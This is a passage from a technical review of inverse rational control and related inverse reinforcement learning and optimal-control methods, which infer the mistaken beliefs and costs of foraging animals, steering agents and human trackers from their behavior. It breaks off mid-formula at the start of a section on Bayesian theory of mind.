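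The errors in the rates and the button cost largely cancel out. If box 1 were the only box, an agent that maximizes its average gain per step should open it every ten steps under the true parameters. The estimated rates alone would shorten this interval to eight steps, because food seems to return sooner, and the estimated cost alone would lengthen it to fourteen. Together they give eleven steps, almost the same as the true parameters, so an observer needs a lot of data to tell the two sets of parameters apart.

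Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect them to shrink with more. More data should help wherever two explanations predict even slightly different choices. But in the two-box task without colors, as in the earlier example of the pessimist, scaling beliefs, costs and temperature by a common factor leaves the choices unchanged. Wu and colleagues describe the temperature as learnable, but their table lists no estimate for it. The ambiguity disappears if they fixed the temperature at its true value of 0.2, but if they left it free, no number of observed choices can determine the common factor.

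A later simulation added the color cues and gave the agent a mistaken model. It again ran for 5,000 time steps, with a button cost of 0.3, a walking cost of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.2. The agent overestimated all four rates:

| | True rate | Rate the agent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food vanishes from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
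| Food vanishes from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If we ignore the colors, this agent overestimates the chance of food soon after emptying a box and slightly underestimates it much later. Three steps after emptying box 1, it believes the chance is 0.44 when it is really 0.37. After ten steps, it believes the chance is 0.65 when it is really 0.67.

Wu and colleagues report that the estimated parameters were close to the maximum of the likelihood, and that the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's true ones. They then simulated a second agent with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original agent did, spent similar amounts of time at each location, and had similar intervals between presses and between trips.

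This shows that the algorithm can find a good explanation when the true one is among those it searches. The match in behavior is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent whose errors in rates and costs offset each other would also match the original. The detailed results also come from one data set, described as typical. Repeating the simulation many times would show how much the estimates vary.

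A figure caption in the paper describes this compensation confusingly. According to the caption, the agent expects higher appearance rates and lower disappearance rates, and a higher button cost compensates for the mismatch and explains why the agent opens the boxes less often. This does not fit a comparison between the agent and the real task. The agent assumed higher disappearance rates, and the task has no true button cost to compare with the agent's. The assumed rates should also make the agent open boxes more often. For box 1 alone, without colors, the best interval between openings is four steps under the assumed rates and six under the true ones.

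The caption makes more sense as a comparison between the estimated agent and the simulated one, which the figure shows. If the estimate has food returning too quickly, it needs a higher button cost to reproduce the same behavior. The estimates from the first simulation follow much the same pattern, although only one of the two disappearance rates was estimated too low. On this reading, the caption describes an estimation error rather than a feature of the agent.

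### Seeing what the animal sees

The algorithm assumes that the experimenter sees everything the agent observes: the colors, its own location and the food it finds. The colors are ambiguous, but the agent and the experimenter see the same ones. This assumption holds by construction in a simulation, but a real monkey may look away from a box or misjudge its color. An experimenter who missed this would calculate the wrong beliefs and could then mistake inattention for a wrong rate or an unusual cost. Kwon and colleagues later extended the method to sensory noise that is private to the animal.

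The simulated agent also never learns. Its assumed rates stay the same for all 5,000 steps, however often the boxes disappoint it.

### Real foragers

Nobody appears to have published a fit of this discrete algorithm to a real foraging animal. The tests in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* also used simulated agents. In his 2021 interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Pitkow said his group was applying inverse rational control to worms, mice, monkeys and humans, but was not far enough along to compare them. He has also described applying it to an artificial neural network that learned a foraging task, so the researchers did not write its rules by hand.

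In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, 2024), two macaques performed a similar task, moving freely between two boxes 120 centimeters apart while researchers recorded from their prefrontal cortex. Food arrived after random delays averaging 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the box, and stayed until the monkey pressed a button. There were no color cues. The researchers studied the behavior with correlations and regressions and did not estimate the monkeys' assumed rates or costs.

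Their results suggest that Wu and colleagues' simulated agent would be a poor model of these monkeys. The agent's belief returns to 0 after every press, so its next decision should not depend on whether it received food. The monkeys, however, switched boxes after fewer than 2% of rewarded presses and much more often after unrewarded ones. When they stayed, they also waited longer after a failure, by 10% if the wait before the failed press had been short and by 42% if it had been long. Part of this difference in waiting could come from pooling fast and slow boxes, since a slow box produces more failures and may also encourage longer waits.

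A natural explanation is that the monkeys were learning how quickly each box refilled. Finding a box empty after a long wait is evidence that it refills slowly. The monkeys had good reason to keep learning, because the rates changed without warning during a session. Wu and colleagues had already noted that animals may naturally assume that reward rates vary, even in experiments where they are fixed. A rational model could include this assumption by giving the agent beliefs about the rates as well as about the food. However, dividing each box's refill rate into ten bins would increase the number of belief combinations from 100 to 10,000.

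Shahidi and colleagues also showed that an animal's overall division of effort reveals little about its strategy. According to the matching law, animals divide their responses among options roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each. The researchers simulated one agent that switched boxes after too many failures and knew nothing about timing, and another that knew the exact probability of food in both boxes. Both came close to matching. Inverse rational control has an advantage here because it scores every action in order instead of relying on totals. But Wu and colleagues compared their two agents using overall frequencies and intervals, so the same result is a reason for caution about that comparison.

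In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) reconstructed the decision processes of real rats and mice from their behavior, using models with a small set of internal states and rules for moving between them and choosing actions. Fitting these models requires no prior knowledge of the animal's environment, whereas inverse rational control starts from a detailed model of the task.

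*Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (Alefantis, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Pitkow co-wrote, reports the closest experiment to Wu and colleagues' full task. Three macaques moved among three boxes, each with a screen that shifted from blue to red as the probability of a reward rose. The researchers varied the reliability of this signal by changing the texture on the screen. One monkey's preference for the better boxes barely depended on the signal's reliability. Another's was much stronger when the signal was reliable, with the correlation between a box's quality and its share of presses rising from 0.20 to 0.72.

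Alefantis and colleagues analyzed correlations, switching probabilities and waiting times. They did not fit a POMDP or use inverse rational control, though they named POMDPs as a direction for future work. At the fastest box, rewards took 7 seconds on average to become available, yet one monkey's median interval between presses was 1.3 seconds. A press that soon after the last one has only about a 17% chance of success. The monkey may have overestimated how quickly rewards returned, or found pressing almost effortless. Inverse rational control is meant to distinguish between such explanations.

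Pressing early lost the monkey very little in this version of the task, because the remaining wait for a reward was on average the same whether it pressed or not. In a second version, a reward became likely only after a fairly predictable delay, and a premature press restarted that delay. The same monkey's median interval at the fastest box rose to 10.5 seconds. This is consistent with the monkey having pressed often in the first version because it lost little by doing so. But the researchers also changed the screen to show progress toward the next reward instead of a general probability, so the monkey may have waited longer because it had more information.

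## Extending the method to continuous movement

In the two-box task, Wu and colleagues' algorithm computes a value for every action under every combination of binned beliefs. An animal that steers can turn and move at any speed, so the algorithm can't list all its possible actions. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) developed a version of inverse rational control for continuous movement, and Kwon and colleagues extended it in their 2020 paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

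Both versions use simulated agents in a task called catching fireflies, which neuroscientists had already used with macaques. A target, the firefly, flashes briefly at a random place on the ground of a virtual world. The agent controls its forward and turning speeds, and earns a reward if it stops close enough to the hidden target. As it moves, the ground texture flowing past gives it noisy information about its speed. The texture does not last long enough to provide landmarks, so the agent must track its position by adding up its own movements.

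### Why bins no longer work

The state in the steering task has five variables: two position coordinates, the heading, the forward speed and the turning speed. If the agent's belief is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in five dimensions), describing it takes five numbers for the most likely values and 15 for the uncertainties and correlations. Dividing each of these 20 numbers into ten bins would give $10^{20}$ combinations, compared with 100 in the two-box task.

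Actions cause a similar problem. An agent with a few possible actions can compare their values and take the best one, but a joystick has a continuous range of positions.

The discrete algorithm also has to solve the planning problem again each time it updates its estimate of $\theta$. Rawat and Rust explain that this inner loop required too much computation for large continuous problems, so researchers approximated the solution locally.

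Finally, the experimenter no longer knows everything the agent observes, because a monkey's sense of its own speed includes noise from its nervous system.

### One network for the whole family

Daptardar and colleagues, and later Kwon and colleagues, dealt with the planning problem by training a single pair of neural networks, an actor and a critic, for the whole family of agents. The actor takes a belief and a set of parameters $\theta$ and returns an action. The critic takes a belief, an action and $\theta$, and estimates the action's value.

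Training takes place in simulation. Each episode starts with a random $\theta$ from the range the researcher considers possible, and the simulated world follows that $\theta$. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate $Q(b,a;\theta)$ closer to

$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(b',\,\mathrm{actor}(b';\theta);\,\theta\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent has just received and $b'$ is its new belief. The algorithm also adjusts the actor so that the critic gives its actions higher values. The actor's choice replaces the Bellman equation's search for the best next action.

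During training, every agent's model is correct because the world behaves as the agent assumes. A mismatch between the model and the world appears only when the experimenter uses these agents to explain behavior in the real task, which follows the world parameters $\phi$. For example, an agent trained with a very sensitive joystick will turn too little when the real joystick is less sensitive.

Training in advance saves a lot of computation. In one test, Kwon and colleagues fitted 20 simulated agents, with 400 adjustments of $\theta$ for each. A method that planned again after every adjustment would have to solve 8,000 planning problems, whereas the networks need only one training run. Because the actor is a smooth function of $\theta$, the method can also calculate directly how a small change in any parameter would alter the agent's actions.

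### A Gaussian belief

The agents update their beliefs with an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the new state from the agent's last belief and action, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. The correction is larger when the observation is more reliable relative to the prediction.

Suppose an agent heads straight for a firefly 4 meters away. It assumes that its joystick setting produces a speed of 1 meter per second, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that its visual impression of speed has a standard error of 0.4. The weight it gives to the visual impression is

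$$K = \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.2.$$

If the animal's real speed is 0.8 meters per second, it will on average believe that it is moving at $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ meters per second. It will therefore stop after about 3.33 meters, believing it has covered 4.

A second agent might assume a speed of 1.12 and have sharper vision, with a standard error of 0.2. It weights prediction and vision equally, so it also believes it is moving at 0.96 and stops in the same place on average. An experimenter who knew only the average stopping point could not tell whether an agent had a slightly wrong model and poor vision or a worse model and good vision. But the two agents' stops would scatter slightly differently, and the agents would respond differently to a change in the task. If the experimenter raised the real speed to 1.2 without warning, the first agent would stop at about 4.62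 meters and the second at about 4.14.

The ordinary Kalman filter requires linear dynamics, but steering is nonlinear because the effect of forward movement on position depends on the heading. The extended Kalman filter uses a linear approximation of the dynamics around the current estimate, which works well when the uncertainty is small. If an agent walks 4 meters with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in its heading, the approximation overestimates its average forward progress by 2 centimeters. With a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, the error is about 18 centimeters. Kwon and colleagues also tried particle filters, which use many sample guesses to represent beliefs of any shape, and found the Gaussian approximation reasonable for their task.

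The equations use the same parameters for the actual noise in the agent's senses and the noise the agent assumes. The family of models therefore excludes an animal that overestimates its own eyesight, unless the researcher adds a separate parameter for the actual noise.

### Averaging over what the agent might have seen

The experimenter records the true states and the agent's actions, but not the agent's observations. For any proposed $\theta$, those observations are all the experimenter would still need to compute the agent's beliefs, because the filter is deterministic.

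Kwon and colleagues fill this gap with Monte Carlo expectation-maximization. Their E-step draws random sequences of observations that the agent might have had and runs the filter on each one, instead of calculating probabilities for the agent's beliefs as the discrete E-step did. The algorithm then moves $\theta$ in the direction that makes the record more likely, and repeats.

At each time step, the log-likelihood has four parts: the change in the world, the observation, the belief update and the action. The first depends on $\phi$ and not on $\theta$. Kwon and colleagues also drop the third, because the update is deterministic. Two terms remain:

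$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ln O\big(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t;\theta\big) + \ln \pi\big(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)};\theta\big)\Big]$$

Here $l$ indexes the $L$ sampled sequences. The first term measures how plausible the sampled observations are, given the true states, and it constrains the sensory noise. Assuming too little noise makes observations far from the true state extremely improbable, while assuming too much makes every observation somewhat improbable. The second term measures how well the actions fit the beliefs. It provides all the evidence about rewards, costs and the assumed effect of the joystick, and some about sensory noise, which affects how the agent weighs what it sees.

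Kwon and colleagues define the policy as deterministic, so the calculation needs some spread around the actor's choice, which the softmax policy provided in the discrete version. If the spread is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the second term becomes

$$-\frac{\big(a_t - \mathrm{actor}(b_t^{(l)};\theta)\big)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}$$

plus a constant. The algorithm then looks for the agent whose joystick movements are closest to the animal's.

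Daptardar and colleagues had used a simpler method, which replaces the random samples with the single most probable observation at each moment. If the noise is Gaussian and unbiased, that observation equals the true value, so their method treats the agent as if it had seen everything correctly, whereas sampling allows for the agent's misperceptions.

The samples should also account for the animal's actions. An animal that stops early has probably overestimated its speed, so sampled sequences in which it overestimates its speed should get more weight. Kwon and colleagues' derivation includes this weighting, but their printed algorithm samples observations from the true state alone. Suppose two observations are equally likely in advance, and the recorded action has a probability of 0.6 after one and 0.2 after the other. The action's overall probability is 0.40, but the printed algorithm averages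 the logarithms, which is equivalent to a probability of only 0.35. This shortfall grows as the agent's actions depend more on what it happened to see. Code that followed the printed version exactly could therefore underestimate the sensory noise. The first term would not correct the error, because its gradient is zero on average when the samples come from the model being evaluated.

### Recovery in simulation

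Daptardar and colleagues began with a one-dimensional task in which the agent could only go left, go right or stop, and received no sensory observations. They estimated how far the agent thinks each action moves it (the gain) and how much random variation it expects in its movement. Almost all the true values fell within the 95% confidence intervals. In the two-dimensional task, they estimated separate gains for forward movement and turning, along with the random variation. The inferred beliefs closely matched the simulated agents' own, including those about turning speed and the firefly's position.

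Kwon and colleagues used 500 trajectories, one for each firefly, with about 5 to 15 time points each. They drew 50 samples of the unseen observations. They report that the method accurately recovered the agents' parameters across the whole parameter space. Their graphs show the forward gain, the turning gain and a parameter of the reward function.

In a further test, Kwon and colleagues fitted 20 agents with different parameters using 10, 30 and 100 trajectories. The error in the two gains was a few percent or less, and fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes about four times as many. They expect the same pattern in other tasks, but the amount of data needed for a given accuracy will depend on how much the agent's actions vary with the parameters.

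The gains may be among the easiest parameters to estimate, because they affect every movement of the joystick. The test gives no error rates for sensory noise or the reward parameter.

More detailed recordings of movement do not necessarily separate beliefs from costs either. *Learning vs. minding* demonstrates this with a controller that corrects a deviation $x$, where $\dot{x} = ax + bu$ and $u$ is the control. The controller has learned only a proportion $\varepsilon$ of the true value of $a$. It gives weight $q$ to deviations and weight $r$ to effort. The best control is $u = -Gx$, with

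$$G = \frac{1}{b}\left(\varepsilon a + \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 a^2 + b^2\,\frac{q}{r}}\right).$$

When $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, a controller that knows the dynamics perfectly and weights deviations eight times as heavily as effort has $G = 2$. A controller that believes $a = -0.5$ and weights deviations six times as heavily as effort also has $G = 2$. Both make exactly the same movements, so researchers could not tell them apart with any amount of such data. Steering to a firefly also involves noise, turning and a decision to stop, all of which may help distinguish between explanations, but researchers need to check this for each parameter.

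### The reviewers' objections

In the published NeurIPS reviews, reviewers praised the idea of solving the planning problem once for all values of $\theta$, which one called "clever and elegant." Their main criticism was the lack of real data. The same reviewer considered parameter recovery on simulated data a necessary but insufficient first step, and doubted that neuroscientists would adopt the method without an empirical test.

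Two reviewers also asked how much data the method needs. Kwon and colleagues responded by adding the test with 10, 30 and 100 trajectories and pointing out that subjects in these experiments repeat the task hundreds of times. Both reviewers welcomed the new results.

One reviewer also wanted the model compared with a simpler Bayesian model from an earlier study of the task, using data left out of the fitting. Kwon and colleagues replied that their model essentially contained the earlier ones, which did not address control, and would give the same findings when restricted to them. The reviewer agreed that recovering the older model would be more of a sanity check than a serious comparison. But a model that contains a simpler one can still predict new data worse, because its extra parameters may fit accidental features of the old data, so the reply did not settle whether those parameters were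 worth including.

A third reviewer asked for a standard benchmark, and Kwon and colleagues replied that none existed for continuous POMDPs. After reading the reply, all three reviewers still considered the paper borderline or wanted stronger experiments. NeurIPS accepted it, and the meta-reviewer called it an important contribution whose one important weakness was its experiments.

Chen (2022) later applied the method to real data, reporting a fit to macaques in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*. In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) fitted it to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people. The differences between the groups in any single parameter were small compared with its uncertainty. The groups separated better when the researchers considered all the parameters together and accounted for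 correlations between their errors. So even when a fitted model reproduces someone's movements, its individual parameters can remain quite uncertain.

### The price of training in advance

The likelihood depends on the actor network's actions, which may differ from a rational agent's. Suppose that, for some values of $\theta$, the trained actor turns 5% too weakly. The network would then be a poor fit to a rational animal with those parameters, and the algorithm might infer different parameters to compensate for the error.

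Parameter recovery can miss errors in the trained policy. Daptardar and colleagues used the same policy to generate their test data and to analyze them, so any error in it affected both the data and the analysis. A better test would compare the network with independent solutions at several values of $\theta$. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison for single decisions in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, checking their network against optimal actions calculated by other means.

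Representing beliefs as Gaussian also restricts the method. An agent that remembers the firefly was on either the far left or the far right, but not which side, needs a belief with two peaks. A Gaussian with the same mean would be centered between the two places, where the agent is sure there is no firefly.

Researchers also have to choose the family of models before training the network. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledged that this introduces bias, and that a richer family is harder to compute and interpret. They warned that finding the best-fitting agent does not show that the animal belongs to that family. If researchers later suspect they left out an important assumption, they have to add it and train the network again.

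Chen and colleagues' family of models for their human participants had parameters for control gains, noise in movement and vision, initial uncertainty about the target, and the cost of moving the joystick, with separate values for forward movement and turning. *Visuoinertial and visual feedback in online steering control*, a 2025 study of human steering, used a much smaller family, with everything fixed in advance except the overall sensory noise and the cost of control in each of two conditions. Fixing parameters makes the remaining ones easier to estimate, but any error in the fixed values can distort those estimates.

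Like the agents in the two-box task, these agents never learn. Daptardar and colleagues suggested treating $\theta$ as a slowly changing variable that the agent has beliefs about. This could describe an animal that gradually learns how its joystick works, though researchers would then have to estimate how the animal thinks $\theta$ changes.

### Work since 2025

More recent methods relax some of these assumptions but add others. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, point out that Kwon and colleagues' agents have perfect memories. In Zhu and colleagues' model, an agent's memories of past observations can fade or change, and it acts rationally on the resulting beliefs. Because a changed memory can alter the present belief, the agent has to recalculate its belief from everything it remembers instead of updating its last one.

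Zhu and colleagues infer the quality of the agent's memory and its current belief together. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate memory parameters, each with a set of possible memories, and gives more weight to those that predict the agent's next action well. It uses policies calculated in advance for each candidate parameter. In simulations of a maze where the agent had to remember an object to know which way to turn, the algorithm recovered the memory parameter from fewer than 100 observations. But the maze was a grid of discrete positions, and the method assumes that the agent understands the dynamics correctly. It therefore attributes mistakes to faulty memory, even when Kwon and colleagues' method would attribute them to a wrong internal model.

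*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) presents a method for estimating an agent's costs in continuous nonlinear systems from noisy observations. Its estimates converge to the true values as the amount of data grows, a guarantee that a method built on approximate neural networks lacks. However, only the researcher's measurements are noisy. The agent acts on the true state, so there are no hidden beliefs to infer.

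## Other algorithms that infer mistaken models together with rewards or costs

Inverse rational control limits the trade-off between beliefs and rewards by considering only a small family of agents. Researchers in robotics, movement science and psychology have limited the same trade-off in other ways. Their methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed while estimating the rest.

### When the agent can see the state

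In a fully observed problem, the agent always knows the state, so its internal model can be wrong only about how the state will change. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the inference problem for this case. They distinguish the transition probabilities the agent assumes, which belong to $\theta$, from the true ones, $\phi$, and treat both as unknown. Apart from the starting state, the log-likelihood of a record is

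$$\sum_t \Big[\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta) + \ln T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t;\phi)\Big].$$

The second term uses the observed state changes to estimate the true dynamics. Only the first term contains $\theta$, so the agent's actions are the only evidence for separating its assumptions from its rewards, and they are generally not enough.

Herman and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by assuming that the agent knew the true dynamics. This is the economists' rational expectations assumption again, and here it also lets an observer use the agent's actions as evidence about the world. Their simulated agent crossed terrain based on a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. If such an agent makes long detours around the forest, an observer who has seen few moves there can still infer that they often fail. The method needed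 fewer demonstrations than two earlier ones. But if the agent had overestimated how often moves fail in the forest, its detours would have led the observer to make the same mistake.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) wanted a computer to help people who struggle with unfamiliar controls. Their algorithm uses a person's attempts at training tasks with known rewards to estimate how that person thinks the controls work. It can then use that estimate to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

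Each training task $i$ has its own rewards $R_i$ and action values $Q_i$, but the person brings the same assumed dynamics to all of them. For a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, the mismatch between the values and the assumed dynamics is

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big],$$

where $V_i(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_i(s,a)}$. The mismatch is zero everywhere for a person who plans correctly with their own model. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ and all the action values together to minimize

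$$-\sum_i \sum_t \ln \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

The first part is small when the values explain the person's actions, and the second is small when those values follow from the assumed dynamics and the known rewards. The constant $\rho$ sets their relative weight. Because the algorithm improves the values and the dynamics at the same time, it does not have to solve a complete planning problem for every candidate $\theta$.

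Some ambiguity remains even when the rewards are known. If the person has only one target to reach, their behavior fits a model in which whatever they press takes them straight to it. Observing them with several targets rules this out, because the same button cannot lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people mix up the buttons but never expect a move that no button can produce. They tested the use of several targets and the assumption about buttons on a 7 × 7 grid with simulated users who mixed up the buttons. Estimates improved with more training tasks. The assumption helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

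They also compared their method with a variant of Herman and colleagues' algorithm that estimated rewards and assumed dynamics simultaneously. The variant recovered rewards better than chance but much worse than their method, which first learned the dynamics from training tasks. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually made the correct dynamics too hard to find.

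Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a training task. The players' actions best fit a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. The computer therefore replaced each command with one whose effect in the real game would match what the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

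These results show that the estimate was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slower. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could make the spacecraft easier to fly for anyone with ordinary reaction times. The players may also have given less weight to speed and tilt than the game's reward function did, and the method would attribute any such difference to their model of the physics.

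Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fixed neither the rewards nor the dynamics. They used a prior that favors accurate internal models, and maximized

$$\sum_t \Big[\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta) + \lambda \ln T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big].$$

The second term now contains the agent's assumed dynamics instead of the true ones. An internal model scores better if it predicts what happened, and $\lambda$ sets how much this predictive accuracy counts. Wu and colleagues' printed formula for the two-box task has a similar bias toward correct models, but Wei and colleagues introduced theirs deliberately and let the researcher choose its strength.

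Wei and colleagues tested their method on a simulated expert walking to one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. The method represented the rewards as a probability distribution over the squares, in which the true goal should have a probability of 1. It gave the goal a probability of 0.21 with a weak prior ($\lambda = 0.001$) and 0.43 with $\lambda = 0.5$. With the weak prior, it also inferred an internal model that allowed impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal. Wei and colleagues explain that without enough regularization, the method cannot distinguish high rewards from overly optimistic dynamics. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 gave about the same result as 0.5.

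A preference for accuracy was bound to help here, because the expert's model was accurate. It can make the inference worse when the agent is mistaken. The first term gives the pessimist from the earlier example the same score as an animal with accurate beliefs, because they make the same choices. Any $\lambda$ above zero then tips the result toward accurate beliefs. The researcher would conclude that the pessimist was well informed and had a high cost for opening the box.

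Wei and colleagues' algorithms outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings on standard benchmarks with simulated robots. These tests measured how well the resulting controllers performed, so they do not show that the inferred beliefs were right. Wei and colleagues left the choice of suitable priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

Inverse reinforcement learning has since been applied at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 Google Maps model of route preferences that has 360 million parameters and uses data from 110 million trips. They still list identification among the basic problems that machine learning shares with economics.

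### Separating perception, effort and noise in human movement

People who move slowly or inaccurately may see poorly, dislike effort, have unsteady hands or misunderstand the task. Movement scientists often study these possibilities with a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) model, one of the few partially observable problems with an exact solution. The state $x_t$, such as the positions of a target and a cursor, and the person's observation $y_t$ follow

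$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + V\epsilon_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + W\eta_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the person's action and $\epsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are independent Gaussian noise. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state changes, $C$ describes what the person sees, and $V$ and $W$ set the amounts of noise. The person minimizes the expected value of

$$J = \sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q\,x_t + u_t^\top R\,u_t\right).$$

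For tracking a target, $Q$ penalizes the distance between target and cursor, and $R$ penalizes effort. The best strategy is to estimate the state with a Kalman filter and act in proportion to that estimate:

$$\hat x_t = \tilde x_t + K\,(y_t - C\tilde x_t), \qquad u_t = -L\hat x_t.$$

Here $\tilde x_t$ is the person's prediction before the new observation. The gain $K$ depends on the assumed dynamics and noise, and $L$ on the assumed dynamics and costs. One can therefore calculate the two gains separately, but may not always be able to infer them separately from behavior.

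Suppose a person uses a cursor to follow a target that wanders randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 millimeter per step. The person has blurred vision and sees the target's position with a standard error of 2 millimeters, but finds movement effortless and has perfectly steady hands. The best Kalman gain is 0.39, so the cursor closes on average 39% of the gap at each step. Visual errors also move the cursor randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.78 millimeters per step.

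A person with perfect vision could move in the same way. If this person weights squared movement four times as heavily as squared distance from the target, the best control gain is also 0.39. If their hands also add random movements of 0.78 millimeters, the two people's tracking is statistically identical, and no amount of data from one target of fixed visibility could distinguish them. If a sharper target halved the visual error, the person with blurred vision would close 62% of the gap at each step, while the person with perfect vision would still close 39%.

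*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applied LQG models to data from three earlier tracking experiments. In one of these, people used a computer mouse to follow a randomly moving target, whose contrast differed in each of six conditions. Such tasks measure perception much faster than conventional ones, in which people make hundreds of separate judgments. But researchers had analyzed the data with a Kalman filter alone, treating the cursor as a direct readout of the person's estimate. They therefore attributed all tracking errors to perception, including those due to effort and unsteady hands.

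Straub and Rothkopf compared this ideal observer with three broader models:

- The optimal actor moves the cursor with some motor noise and is uncertain about the cursor's position as well as the target's.
- The bounded actor also minds the effort of moving.
- The subjective actor can also be wrong about how the target moves. For example, it may expect the target to keep drifting in one direction when each step is in fact independent of the last, and so overshoot.

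Each model contains the previous one as a special case, so if a cost or mistaken assumption plays no role, its estimated value should have no effect. Statistical comparisons strongly favored the models that included action over models of perception alone.

The researchers could also check the estimates of perceptual uncertainty against a conventional experiment, in which people compared two stimuli. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, updated the results after finding that their code had multiplied the conventional estimates by √2 instead of dividing by it. These are the ratios of the uncertainty inferred from tracking to the conventional estimate:

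| | Originally reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, five higher contrasts | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Subjective actor, five higher contrasts | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| Ideal observer, lowest contrast | 2.93 | 5.87 |
| Subjective actor, lowest contrast | 2.20 | 4.40 |

Straub and Rothkopf say that the correction does not qualitatively change their conclusions. The subjective actor's estimate is still about 31% lower than the ideal observer's at the higher contrasts. But in the original figures, modeling action seemed to almost reconcile the two experiments, while in the corrected figures they still differ by more than a factor of two. The gap may remain because tracking involves perceptual demands that the conventional task lacks, or because the model still counts other sources of error as perceptual uncertainty.

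The standard LQG model also assumes that noise does not depend on what the person does. In real movements, stronger commands produce more variable results, so a person might move gently for accuracy as well as to save effort. Schultheis and colleagues included this dependence in their method for estimating costs. They tested it on simulated arm movements with unknown costs for effort, final velocity and final acceleration. The typical error of their estimates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. Ignoring the dependence of noise on the command raised the error to 1.77, and a method given the average noise level had an error of 0.70.

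Schultheis and colleagues then fitted their model to recordings of a macaque reaching for targets, and simulations with the estimated costs looked much like the real movements. This similarity shows that the model can describe reaching, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, and errors in the assumed noise could distort the estimates.

In 2023, Straub and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear movement and to records that show a person's movements but not the commands behind them. In their most relevant test, an agent had to reach a target in a partly dark room. It could see its own position better near a light, so it went toward the light before turning to the target. An observer might conclude that it liked being near the light. To allow for this, the researchers included a cost for horizontal distance from the light, $c\,(x_1-5)^2$, where $x_1$ is the agent's horizontal position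 and the light is at 5, and they set the true $c$ to zero.

From 100 simulated paths, Straub and colleagues' method correctly inferred that $c$ was close to zero and that the agent went to the light to reduce its uncertainty. A comparison method without an explicit model of perception inferred that the agent liked that side of the room. The success of Straub and colleagues' method depended on knowing how visibility changed with distance from the light. They warn that with more unknown parameters, different explanations may fit equally well.

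These methods approximate the solution to the control problem near the observed movements. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to produce good continuous actions for a wide range of perceptual uncertainties, prior beliefs and costs. As with Kwon and colleagues' actor network, the computationally intensive training happens only once. The researchers then infer a probability distribution over a person's parameters instead of a single best estimate, so the result can show that several combinations of prior beliefs and costs remain plausible. In simulations, these distributions closely matched exact solutions where those exist.

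More recently, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, argue that inverse models could recover the uncertainties and costs behind everyday behavior, such as slowing down and looking closer to one's feet when walking over rough ground. They propose starting with laboratory tasks that share the structure of such behavior. *Study protocol TransTAM* describes a plan to use the tracking method in research on emotional disorders, to estimate people's motor variability, effort costs and beliefs about the target's motion.

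### How people infer each other's beliefs and desires

People also face this inference problem when they watch someone else. Bayesian theory of mind models an observer who assumes that others act sensibly, given what they want and believe. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula modeled on work by Baker and colleagues (2017). The probability of a goal $g$ and a history of beliefs $b_{0:T}$, given the agent's actions $a_{1:T}$, is proportional to

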